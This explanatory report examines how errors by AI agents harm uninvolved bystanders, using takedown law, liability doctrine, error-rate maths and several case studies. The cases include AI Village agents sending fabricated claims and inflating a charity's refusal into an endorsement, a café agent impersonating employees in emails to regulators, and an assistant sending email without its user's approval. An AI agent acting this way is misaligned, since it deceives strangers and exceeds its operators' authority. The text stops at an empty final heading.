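# Harm to uninvolved third parties from the errors of AI agents

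## What does it mean for an AI agent to harm a bystander?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or filing forms, with little or no human approval of each step. People and businesses use agents to write code, buy goods, answer customers and draft official complaints. If an agent puts the wrong name or web address in a complaint, a stranger may have to answer an accusation that nobody meant for them. That stranger is a bystander, meaning a person harmed by an agent's action who is neither its operator nor its user and has no part in the matter the agent was handling.

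Researchers define "agent" differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required an agent to work with minimal oversight, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, change things in the world through software tools, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. It required only moderate autonomy, so a system could qualify while still depending on its user for critical decisions. A program that only compares uploaded songs with a catalogue and sends out notices would fail the last requirement. But a person it wrongly accuses is in much the same position as someone harmed by an agent's error, and much of the evidence about automated error comes from such programs because they have been running for far longer than AI agents.

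### The parties

Suppose a small shop that sells handmade lamps on an online marketplace discovers that another seller has copied its photographs. The owner subscribes to an agent service and tells the agent to find the listings that use the shop's pictures and get them taken down. The agent correctly identifies the copier, Northlight Lamps, but on the complaint form it enters the account of Northlight Lamp Co., a different business whose owner photographs her own stock. The marketplace removes nine of her listings and, because she has had complaints before, suspends her account.

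The shop is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and on whose behalf it acts. The developer is the company that built the model or the agent software. These are often two companies, because most agent products run on another company's model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The marketplace is the intermediary, which receives a message and acts on it against someone. A web host, search engine, bank or public authority can fill the same role. The suspended seller is the bystander. The agent's error is a misdirection, meaning that a message, claim or accusation reaches or names the wrong person or thing. The copier is a party to the dispute and so not a bystander, even though the copier might have a grievance if the agent had complained about the right account but overstated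 the number of stolen photographs.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) divides the parties differently. It uses "vendor" for the company that hosts the model and "victim" for anyone who experiences or observes the harmful behaviour, which includes the platform as well as the person. These categories work well enough for tracing an agent to its owner, which is the paper's purpose, but they are too coarse for the lamp case, where the agent affected the seller only indirectly, by submitting a form that the marketplace then acted on.

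Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists usually model two parties, the agent and whoever gives it its goal. The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, also includes the third party with whom the agent deals. That third party can often hold the principal (the person represented) to a deal, and it can sue a human agent who exceeded the authority given. But it is typically a trading partner, such as a seller taking an order. In the Northlight Lamp Co. case, the marketplace comes closest to being this third party. The company's owner is further removed, because she took no order and dealt with nobody.

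Several studies of AI agents have noted harm to people who had no part in delegating the task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 documented failures and observes that the person who delegates, the person harmed and the person who must repair the damage are often different. In one incident, an agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waitlist and could not restore their place. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports that effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but that the people affected were seldom notified or given a way to challenge what the agent had done.

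### Error, abuse and harm to the agent's own user

This report covers errors by AI agents that harm someone with no part in the matter, where the operator meant no harm. The Northlight Lamp Co. case would not qualify if the shop had known the seller was innocent and had complained anyway to get rid of a competitor. The seller's loss would be the same, but the cause would be deliberate abuse of the complaint channel. If the agent had deleted the shop's own listings by mistake, that would not qualify either, because the loss would fall on the person who chose to use the agent.

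Chocron and colleagues draw the first of these distinctions by the operator's intent. They call harm unintentional if the operator did not seek it, however severe it was and whether or not the operator is ultimately responsible. Harm caused by a grossly careless operator can therefore still count as error. They attribute unintentional harm to the agent misreading or over-pursuing its goal, to the operator setting the task up badly, and to content the agent encounters during the task. In one of their examples, a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. In another, a badly configured price-monitoring agent overloads somebody else's server with requests.

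The distinction between error and abuse is less clear in prompt injection, where an outsider plants hidden instructions on a web page and an agent follows them. Chocron and colleagues class this as unintentional because the operator is innocent, although the outsider is plainly a wrongdoer. In practice, an intermediary often cannot tell error from malice. The marketplace receives the same form with the same false claim whether the shop was mistaken or lying. Records of bad complaints therefore tend to mix the two, and where they do, the discussion has to cover abuse as well.

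Harm to the user has its own literature. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines the owner as the entity that deploys an agent, gives it access to resources and is accountable for its actions, and studies how agents damage that entity. Riedl and Desai use a broader term, "errant tool", for an agent that exceeds its user's wishes, whether the victim is the user or a bystander. Their examples include a shopping agent that spent $31.43 of its user's money on a dozen eggs, and a hypothetical agent that is asked how to get out of a boring lecture and phones in a bomb threat, which harms everyone in the building. Owners have some protection that bystanders lack, because they chose the tool, can usually switch it off, and may have a contract with the company that sold it.

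### What a bystander can lose

The most ordinary loss is time. The owner of Northlight Lamp Co. has to read the notice, work out what it refers to, find her original photo files and write to the marketplace. She would lose those hours even if the marketplace restored everything the same day.

An agent's error can also take away a person's work or income. The suspended seller loses her listings and sells nothing until the suspension ends. A writer or musician could similarly have a page or recording taken down, which may matter to them even if it earned nothing.

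A bystander's reputation can also suffer. Regular customers who find the shop empty may suspect the seller of wrongdoing, and the complaint may stay on the account and affect how the marketplace treats the next one. Finally, a bystander can be investigated. The marketplace may ask for invoices and proof of identity. When a fraud report goes to a bank, a benefits office or the police, the investigation itself can be worse for the bystander than its outcome.

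Existing lists of agent harms partly cover harm to bystanders. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, has categories for financial, reputational and lost-opportunity harm, among others. It sorts harms by the kind of damage, so a user's loss and a stranger's can fall in the same category. Which of the four losses occurred matters to a bystander because the law treats them very differently, and lost time and lost sales are among the hardest to get compensation for.

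### Notice and takedown

The lamp complaint is a takedown notice, a formal request that an intermediary remove or delist material said to break the law, most often copyright law. In the United States, the procedure comes from section 512 of the copyright statute, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A host that follows it gets a "safe harbor" and owes no money damages for its users' infringements. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a public guide, lists what a notice must contain: a signature, the work allegedly copied, the offending material and where to find it, contact details, a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and a statement that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the copyright owner. The host must then remove the material "expeditiously", and no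 one has to establish that the complaint is true before it does. It must also promptly tell the user who posted the material, who may send a counter-notice formally asking for it to be restored. Hosts must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, so a complaint about photographs can lead to a shop being suspended.

Hosts have had two reasons to remove material before examining a complaint closely. Under the statute, as printed in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a host that takes material down in good faith is not liable to anyone for doing so, even if the material turns out to be lawful. For material its users posted, it keeps this protection only if it notifies them and honours their counter-notices. The second reason is that a host that ignores a valid notice risks losing its safe harbor. That reason weakened in March 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Cox v.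 Sony* that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it; knowing about the infringement is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) reports two concurring justices' concern that providers now have little reason to comply with the DMCA at all. Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, doubts that the ruling frees platforms to ignore notices. Either way, good-faith removal still carries no liability, so a cautious host has no new reason to examine complaints more closely.

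### Negligence and strict liability

The seller has no contract with the shop or with the developer of its agent. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that, in English law, negligence often determines who bears an unintended loss in that situation. American law has the same basic structure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them), that the defendant breached this duty by acting carelessly, that the claimant suffered damage of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the damage. Proving causation means showing both that the damage would not have happened without the breach and that the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify liability.

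Each element of the lamp seller's negligence claim is open to dispute. She would have to show that a shop she had never heard of owed her a duty of care, and that letting an agent file complaints without review was careless. The shop will argue that the marketplace itself decided to suspend her. Her lost sales are also pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, and courts have generally been less willing to allow negligence claims for it. Her claim could still succeed. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, coordinated a statement on such non-deliberate harms, presented in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement's conclusion is that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable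 harm.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took care. In product liability, for example, someone injured by a defective product can recover from the business that sold it by proving the sale, the defect, the injury and the causal link. Courts justify this partly by saying that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can. If the shop had checked its agent's work diligently and the wrong complaint had still got through, the seller would probably recover nothing under negligence, but she would be paid under a strict rule that covered this kind of harm.

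### Why scale matters

Human assistants complain about the wrong seller too, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to repetition. A clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent keeps placing them until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent. If the lamp shop's agent routinely confuses similar trading names, it will do so in every complaint that involves them. The paper describes expected harm as the probability of failure multiplied by the exposure, the agent's authority to act and the propagation of the error, summed over every party the action reaches.

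Cheap sending also changes which messages are worth sending. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, start from the standard economic assumption that people submit a request when the benefit they expect exceeds the cost of submitting it. Applied to complaints, let *p* be the probability that a complaint names the right seller, *b* the value of a correct complaint to the operator, and *c* the cost of sending one. Sending pays when

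*p* × *b* > *c*

Suppose a correct takedown is worth $50 to the shop. If an employee spends $20 worth of time on each complaint, filing one is profitable only when its chance of being right is above 40%. If an agent does the job for five cents, the threshold falls to 0.1%. These figures are invented, and real shops have other reasons not to accuse people at random, but lower filing costs make weaker complaints profitable. At five cents each, 10,000 complaints cost the operator $500. If 2% of them are wrong and each wrongly accused seller spends three hours sorting it out, those sellers lose 600 hours in total, which are not part of the operator's costs.

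Economists call such a cost an externality, and liability is one way to put it back into the calculation. If the operator had to pay an amount *L* for every wrong complaint, sending would pay only when

*p* × *b* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

If *L* is $100, about two-thirds of the agent's complaints would have to be correct, and making complaints even cheaper would hardly lower the required share.

The best evidence that easier writing shifts work onto recipients comes from public bodies. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand for government services, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI use. Some German social courts largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in caseload in 2025. Longer submissions can also add to the burden. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in US federal civil courts, found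 that complaints flagged as AI-written were more often dismissed and ended at earlier stages, which still leaves the courts with much screening work. Neither study measures misdirected messages. Schmitz and colleagues also make no claim about how much of any surge AI caused, and in almost all of their cases a person submitted the AI-written text by hand. An agent that also fills in and sends the form removes that effort.

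## How does an automated message or accusation reach the wrong person?

Before an agent sends a complaint, it has to interpret its instructions, find something to complain about, work out who is responsible and write the claim. A person or another program may check the draft. The agent then sends it, and an intermediary decides what to do. A mistake at any of these steps can involve a bystander, and it often goes uncorrected because each later step relies on the results of earlier ones.

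### From the instruction to a name and address

Suppose the owner of the lamp shop tells the agent to "deal with everyone using our pictures". The owner means the copier, but the agent may also accuse a magazine that reviewed the lamps and a customer who posted a photo of her living room. Even if the agent identifies every page and author correctly, it could still accuse people the shop has no complaint against.

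Wang and colleagues classified 695 incidents. The most common failure, found in 261 of them, was an agent going beyond what its user understood they had delegated. In 170 of those cases, the user was involved at every step. In one, an image generator lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The count is therefore better evidence of how loosely AI systems interpret requests than of how complaint agents behave, and it covers only publicly reported incidents.

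The system usually finds targets by searching for signs such as a title, a name or a similar image, but innocent material can contain the same signs. Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns* describes an automated copyright system that flagged information about a NASA mission because the mission shared its name with a model.

An agent must next decide who is behind the page, and names are poor identifiers. In December 2025 the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert booking after the organisers, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, read online that he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring, which was false. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), Google's AI-generated search summary had mixed his biography with that of another man with the same last name.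 The First Nation later apologised. MacIsaac sued Google for defamation but ended the lawsuit in August 2026, as The Canadian Press reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). This error was in a search summary, but an agent that looked him up before filing a complaint could have made the same one. Credit bureaus have similarly put strangers' debts in people's files.

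An automated message can have the right name on it and still go to an out-of-date address. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017) draws on accounts from 29 online services and six major senders of takedown notices, but not from the people whose material the notices targeted. One service said 7 to 8% of the requests it received concerned material that was not on its servers. Another received requests for material it had removed a year or two before. Such notices waste the service's time, but it has nothing to take down. An outdated address does more harm when someone else is now using it, as happens when a domain name or phone number gets a new owner.

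A language model can also make up an address. It produces text that resembles its training data, so if it cannot find a contact address, it may supply one in a common format, such as "info@" followed by the firm's name. That address may belong to another business.

### From the claim to the removal

When the agent writes the claim, it can also invent facts. Wang and colleagues describe a German journalist whom Microsoft's Copilot portrayed as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. His name had appeared in print beside those crimes, but Copilot got his role wrong. A Munich court found that Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, a ruling Google disputes (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). If an agent made the same kind of error in a fraud report to a bank, the false claim would be the whole accusation.

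Other claims are only partly accurate. Urban and colleagues heard of requests to remove entire comment threads because of one infringing link, and whole pages of search results that included lawful material. Sending notices in bulk makes such errors more likely. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2019), a study of complaints covering 1.05 billion web addresses, found that the average notice listed 560 addresses on 31 domains. If 1% of the addresses were wrong, an average notice would contain five or six mistakes under a single statement of good faith. Only 9% of the listed senders were the rights owners, so most notices came from someone who might not know which uses the owner had permitted.

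A reviewer may catch these errors, but only by checking the evidence, because a fluent false claim looks like a fluent true one. Wang and colleagues count 152 incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In one, the consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with fabricated references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted the fabrications after publication. Large senders of copyright notices told Urban and colleagues that they add human checks to their automated systems, but acknowledged that most decisions involve no person.

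An agent can multiply a single error by sending the same accusation to a host, a search engine and a payment company, each of which can act on it separately. It may also continue after someone has noticed the error. Wang and colleagues report that an incident-management bot at an Australian telecommunications firm kept dispatching technicians in error while staff were trying to stop it.

The intermediary is the last party that could stop the message. Most of the services in Urban and colleagues' study received few notices and still reviewed them by hand. Those that received tens of thousands or millions a year often no longer had people review most automated notices. When in doubt, most services removed the material.

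In December 2024, a complaint about one page took all of itch.io, a marketplace for independent games, offline. Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn't their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) reports the competing accounts. BrandShield, a brand-protection company that describes its platform as AI-driven, had flagged the page, about the video game *Funko Fusion*, on behalf of the toy company Funko. Funko said the page imitated the game's development website. Leaf Corcoran, itch.io's founder, said it appeared to be a fan page with screenshots and links to the official site.

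By Corcoran's account, BrandShield reported "fraud and phishing" separately to itch.io's host and to its registrar, the company that manages its domain name. Corcoran removed the page, disabled the user's account and told both companies. The host closed the case. The registrar never replied, and a few days later the domain stopped working. Corcoran assumes that an automatic process disabled the domain because nobody had closed the ticket.

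Funko and BrandShield said they had asked for only the one page to be removed, and blamed the service providers. Corcoran suspects that BrandShield chose the more serious accusation to get a faster response, which would make this partly a case of abuse. The dispute over one page cut off everyone else who sold games on the site, days after itch.io had dealt with the page.

Senders often get no signal that a message was wrong. The removal of nine listings looks like success to the lamp shop's agent whether or not the listings belonged to the copier. Unless the seller objects and the objection reaches the operator, the agent has no reason to treat the next similar trading name differently.

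### Where the failures originate

Chocron and colleagues sort unintentional harm into agent-side, operator-side and environment-side failures. Agent-side failures include misreading a goal or pursuing it too far, as when the customer-retention agent turned to harassment. They also include attempting things beyond the agent's capabilities and adopting harmful intermediate objectives.

Operator-side failures include loops that retry without limit, overly broad instructions such as "resolve all complaints", and actions outside the intended scope. Environment-side failures include prompt injection and poisoned data. Chocron and colleagues regard the outside attacker as the immediate cause of environment-side failures, although the operator, as the account holder, remains responsible for the session.

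Some errors are hard to categorize. If the agent acts on "deal with everyone using our pictures" by accusing a magazine, the shop may say that the agent misread a reasonable instruction, while the developer may say that the instruction was too broad. The answer could affect who pays. A mistake of identity is also hard to place, because an agent that confuses Northlight Lamps with Northlight Lamp Co. may have understood its goal. The taxonomy covers only the agent, its operator and its surroundings, so it excludes a registrar that ignores a reply. Chocron and colleagues illustrate the categories with examples but do not count cases, so the taxonomy does not show which source of failure is most common.

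### Fixed matching and language models

Older enforcement systems are much simpler than AI agents. A keyword system searches for set words, such as the title of a film. A fingerprint system computes a short numerical summary of a recording or video and compares it with those of works in a catalogue, so it can recognise a copy even if it has been renamed. YouTube's Content ID, which checks uploads against a library of works, accounts for 99% of copyright actions on the site, according to Plagiarism Today.

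Automated takedown systems can detect a resemblance to something on a list, but they cannot tell whether the use is lawful. They may flag a film review, for example, because it contains the film's title or a clip. Such mistakes are fairly easy to understand, and an operator who learns that a title is also the name of a space mission can add an exception. Plagiarism Today, whose author sells takedown services carried out by people, considers these mistakes very rare relative to the number of notices sent and notes that the systems usually search only sites already known for infringement. But Urban and colleagues examined large samples of notices and found that surprisingly high percentages were of questionable validity.

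An agent built on a language model can look for targets that nobody listed in advance and write a different accusation for each. Plagiarism Today describes an intermediate case in which Tracer, a brand-protection company, sent notices on Nintendo's behalf about AI-generated images of Mario and other characters. Tracer's AI assistant, Flora, detects possible problems, gathers evidence and recommends what to do, and people approve every action. An agent working without that approval would have to decide whether each image it found was infringing, which is a hard legal question even for a well-informed person.

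Good writing also removes a warning sign that intermediaries have used. One service told Urban and colleagues that it looked more closely at notices with misspellings or poorly thought-out arguments, though several said the best predictor of a bad notice was a first-time or occasional sender. A language model will write a polished notice for anyone. The services' accounts suggest that better prose will get more weak complaints past reviewers, but this is an inference, because the interviews took place before language-model agents existed.

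### Why a rare target produces mostly wrong notices

A system can be right about almost every page it examines and still send mostly wrong notices. Suppose it scans 1,000,000 pages, of which 1,000 infringe. If it catches 99% of the infringing pages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it sends 990 correct notices and 4,995 wrong ones. The wrongly flagged pages are called false positives.

If an automated system scans a million pages, 1,000 of which are infringing, and catches 99% of those, it sends 990 correct notices. If it also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 innocent pages, it sends 4,995 wrong ones. About 83% of its 5,985 notices are then wrong, although it errs on only about 0.5% of the pages, because innocent pages far outnumber infringing ones.

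Let *r* be the share of pages that infringe, *h* the share of infringing pages the system catches, and *f* the share of innocent pages it flags. Then

share of notices that are wrong = *f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + *hr*]

Catching more infringers would barely reduce the share of wrong notices, because even if *h* were 100%, the system would send only ten more correct ones. To bring that share down to 10%, the system could send at most 110 wrong notices, which means flagging about 1 innocent page in 9,000 instead of 1 in 200.

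Now suppose that the intermediary acts on 90% of both the correct and the mistaken notices. It removes 891 infringing pages and about 4,496 innocent ones. If people object to 1% of the wrongful removals, it receives about 45 objections. Even if it upheld all of them, more than 4,400 wrongful removals would stand. An operator who judged the system by objections would see about 45 in nearly 5,400 removals and conclude that the system was wrong less than 1% of the time.

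The picture changes if the system searches only known pirate sites. Say that these sites hold 1,000 of the million pages, and that 800 of those pages infringe. With the same detection rates, the results are:

| | All pages | Known pirate sites only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pages scanned | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Infringing pages among them | 1,000 | 800 |
| Correct notices | 990 | 792 |
| Wrong notices | 4,995 | 1 |
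| Share of notices that are wrong | 83% | 0.1% |

The narrower search produces 198 fewer correct notices and 4,994 fewer wrong ones. The false-positive rate might well be higher on pirate sites, where non-infringing pages can look much like infringing ones. But even if the system flagged 10% of the non-infringing pages there, it would send only 20 wrong notices, about 2.5% of the notices it sent.

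Some senders of infringement notices already adjust their checks to the type of site. One told Urban and colleagues that a person first decides whether a site is dedicated to infringement. Material on those sites then gets less scrutiny, while material on fan sites and other community sites gets an additional review. An agent free to search the whole web moves from the right-hand column of the table towards the left, so it would need a far lower false-positive rate than the older systems to protect bystanders equally well.

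### Why errors do not average out

Checking every flagged page a second time would reduce the number of wrong notices, but how much depends on whether the second check repeats the first one's mistakes. If it had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would pass about 980 of the 990 correct notices and only 25 of the 4,995 wrong ones, and the share of notices that are wrong would fall from 83% to about 2.5%. If it repeated half of the first check's mistakes, about 2,500 wrong notices would remain, and the share would still be 72%.

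When two copies of one model read the same complaint, their errors are less likely to be independent than those of two people with different habits, because a name that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other. A thousand copies may make no more errors overall than a thousand clerks, but they repeatedly target the same sellers by mistake.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives an equivalent wrong answer on every run. The paper tests for this by comparing 15 random samples with the model's default answer. An operator who treats agreement between runs as proof that an answer is correct will accept all of these errors.

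Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a question, and *n*ₐ of them are the particular answer *a*, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same is

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose an agent tries eight times to identify a copier and is wrong six times. If five of the wrong attempts name Northlight Lamp Co. and one names another shop, *C* is 20/30, or about 0.67, and Northlight wins the vote. If all six had named different shops, *C* would be zero and the correct answer would win with two votes.

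Althoubi ran the same models with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Across five sets of test questions and two model sizes, *C* was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also cut the share of questions the models usually got wrong by a factor of 2.7 on average, so the overall benefit of voting hardly changed. An operator would have fewer errors to deal with, but repeated runs would be less likely to expose the ones that remained. Weighting the votes by signs of the model's confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

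Using a different company's model for the second check helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

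Larger panels have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

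*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The effect on averaging is easy to calculate. If *n* forecasters have equally variable errors with correlation *ρ* between each pair, the variance of their average error, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is

[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*

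Three independent forecasters would cut the variance by two-thirds. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would cut it by about half, and the three models would cut it by only 15%.

None of these studies tested agents that send complaints, and multiple-choice questions make wrong answers more likely to match because there are few to choose from. An agent picking a name from the whole web has many more wrong names to choose from. But when the true target has one obvious lookalike, as Northlight Lamps does, the choice resembles a multiple-choice question with one tempting wrong answer.

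Several unrelated operators can also target the same person if their agents make similar judgments. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, without sharing a list or consulting each other, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent random rankings, the figure would be about 0.3%. Some of that gap reflects sound agreement about who suits the job. But agents can also share mistakes. If one business's complaint agent misidentifies a seller because of its trading name, agents run by other businesses could do the same.

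## What has happened when agents contacted strangers?

Nobody counts the unsolicited messages that AI agents send, so the share that go wrong is unknown. The known cases came to light when a recipient complained in public or an operator published what its agent had done. Operators who publish are often running experiments and may give their agents more freedom than a business would. The cases are useful mainly for their detail, since several include the agent's instructions, its actions and the operator's response.

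### Emails to charities, journalists and programmers

The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, an experiment in which several AI agents share a group chat and each have a computer, an email account and internet access. Sage gives them open-ended goals, which in autumn 2025 included "reduce global poverty as much as you can" and creating a popular daily puzzle game like *Wordle*.

An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits. It and three other Claude agents then emailed charities to promote the tool, and emailed games journalists and podcast hosts to pitch their puzzle game. According to Tekofsky's post *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, they attempted about 300 emails in two weeks, most of which contained false statements. Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. The post originally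 said that the agents had "sent" about 300, which made the number of people affected look several times larger than it was.

One false claim became more exaggerated as the agents repeated it. Heifer International, the only charity that answered, turned the tool down in separate replies to two agents. The agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the reply it received as evidence that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. It later told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but another agent had run that test. The agent running Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool. The agent running Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it around the world, although the agent's own notes recorded the refusal.

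The charities that received these emails lost a little time. The agents put Heifer's reputation at risk by telling other charities that it endorsed a product it had rejected. Tekofsky does not report that anyone acted on the claim, but a charity that did so and regretted it might well have blamed Heifer.

The emails about the puzzle game were mostly accurate at first. After five or ten emails, the Claude agents began to add invented users, testimonials and engagement figures. An operator who checked only the first few would have missed most of the errors. GPT-5 also made up endorsements in the seven emails it sent. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, too few to show that it was more reliable.

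On Christmas Day 2025, the agents in AI Village had the goal "Do random acts of kindness." One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, decided to thank well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. Pike responded to its email with a furious public post. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) worked out how the email had come about. AI Village publishes detailed logs of its agents' work. Willison downloaded the data behind that day's page and used an AI coding tool to extract the entries about Pike.

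The first of these entries, at 18:37 UTC, records that the agent had found Pike's email address. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change reveals its author's email address, and the agent had used this trick. Its session ended before it could write anything, so it started another and typed a subject line. In the next session it typed six paragraphs of thanks. At 18:43 it reported that it had clicked "send" and that its sent folder had grown from 58 emails to 59. It had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who created other programming languages, and was considering whom to thank next.

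The email reached the man the agent meant to thank, so it was not misdirected. Most of the earlier emails had bothered no one because the agents had invented the addresses. This time the agent found a real address and checked it, so a more capable agent may well reach more strangers.

Willison expected agents to make factual mistakes, but he objected to the organisers letting them send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He argued that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also criticised the email's signature, "Claude Opus 4.5", because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had developed the model but had no part in running the experiment.

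Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the agents had emailed few people until recently. The organisers had given them accounts to see how well they could manage real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. The organisers had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith conceded that they should probably have done this earlier, during the poverty project, but thought the emails had wasted very little time.

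He is probably right about the time, since a person can read and delete a thank-you note in a minute. But Pike was angry that AI companies consumed vast resources and then had a machine thank him for striving for simpler software. Many people who receive a stray message from an agent will lose only a minute, but some will be far more annoyed than the lost time would explain.

### A café in Stockholm

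Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, had an AI agent run a Stockholm café that opened in mid-April 2026. The agent, nicknamed Mona and powered by Google's Gemini, managed nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, the Daily Sabah reported.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff said they would probably explode. It also bought 6,000 napkins, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Andon Labs paid for these purchases. But when Mona noticed a mistake, the supplier's staff often had to deal with several emails from it, headed "EMERGENCY", to cancel or change the order.

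Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through the online service of the police, who handle these permits in Stockholm. It attached a sketch it had generated of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. The police have less choice about whom they deal with than a supplier, who has agreed to do business with the café and can refuse its next order.

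PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. If those emails also contained mistakes, the regulators would have had reason to hold the employees responsible for statements they never made.

The Daily Sabah reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, although much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs. Andon Labs could see its own losses in these figures, but not the time that suppliers and police officers spent on Mona's mistakes, because it didn't pay for that time.

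Andon Labs reported these incidents itself, and the café's baristas displayed Mona's oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Willison thinks it is unethical to run experiments that take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. He considers the café worse than the email to Pike because the suppliers and the police had to deal with the errors. He thinks the operator's staff should approve outgoing actions that affect other people.

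### An email from the user's own account

AI Village's emails came from accounts that identified the sender as an AI system, but an assistant connected to a person's own email account writes under that person's name. In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, reported that an assistant called Instinct had sent an email from her account without asking her. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) describes the email as innocuous. Stanton said the incident had broken her trust, and she disconnected the assistant from her email.

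Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct, later said it took testers' security concerns seriously and had changed the assistant to block certain actions. The product was still in private testing at the time.

The database lists Stanton and other users as the people harmed, not whoever received the email. That is reasonable for a harmless message, but if the assistant had sent a complaint or an accusation, the recipient would have had good reason to believe Stanton wrote it.

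Another register, unlike the first, does not count the case as an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitors news reports of AI incidents, and OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* calls the case a "hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but nobody had documented any. Neither register can include an email that its recipient deleted without telling anyone, so their totals are a poor guide to how often agents bother strangers.

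More people can now give an agent this kind of access. Anthropic's Claude assistant can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without the user approving each one, if the user has turned that option on. When OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) covered the feature in August, nobody had reported any incidents.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

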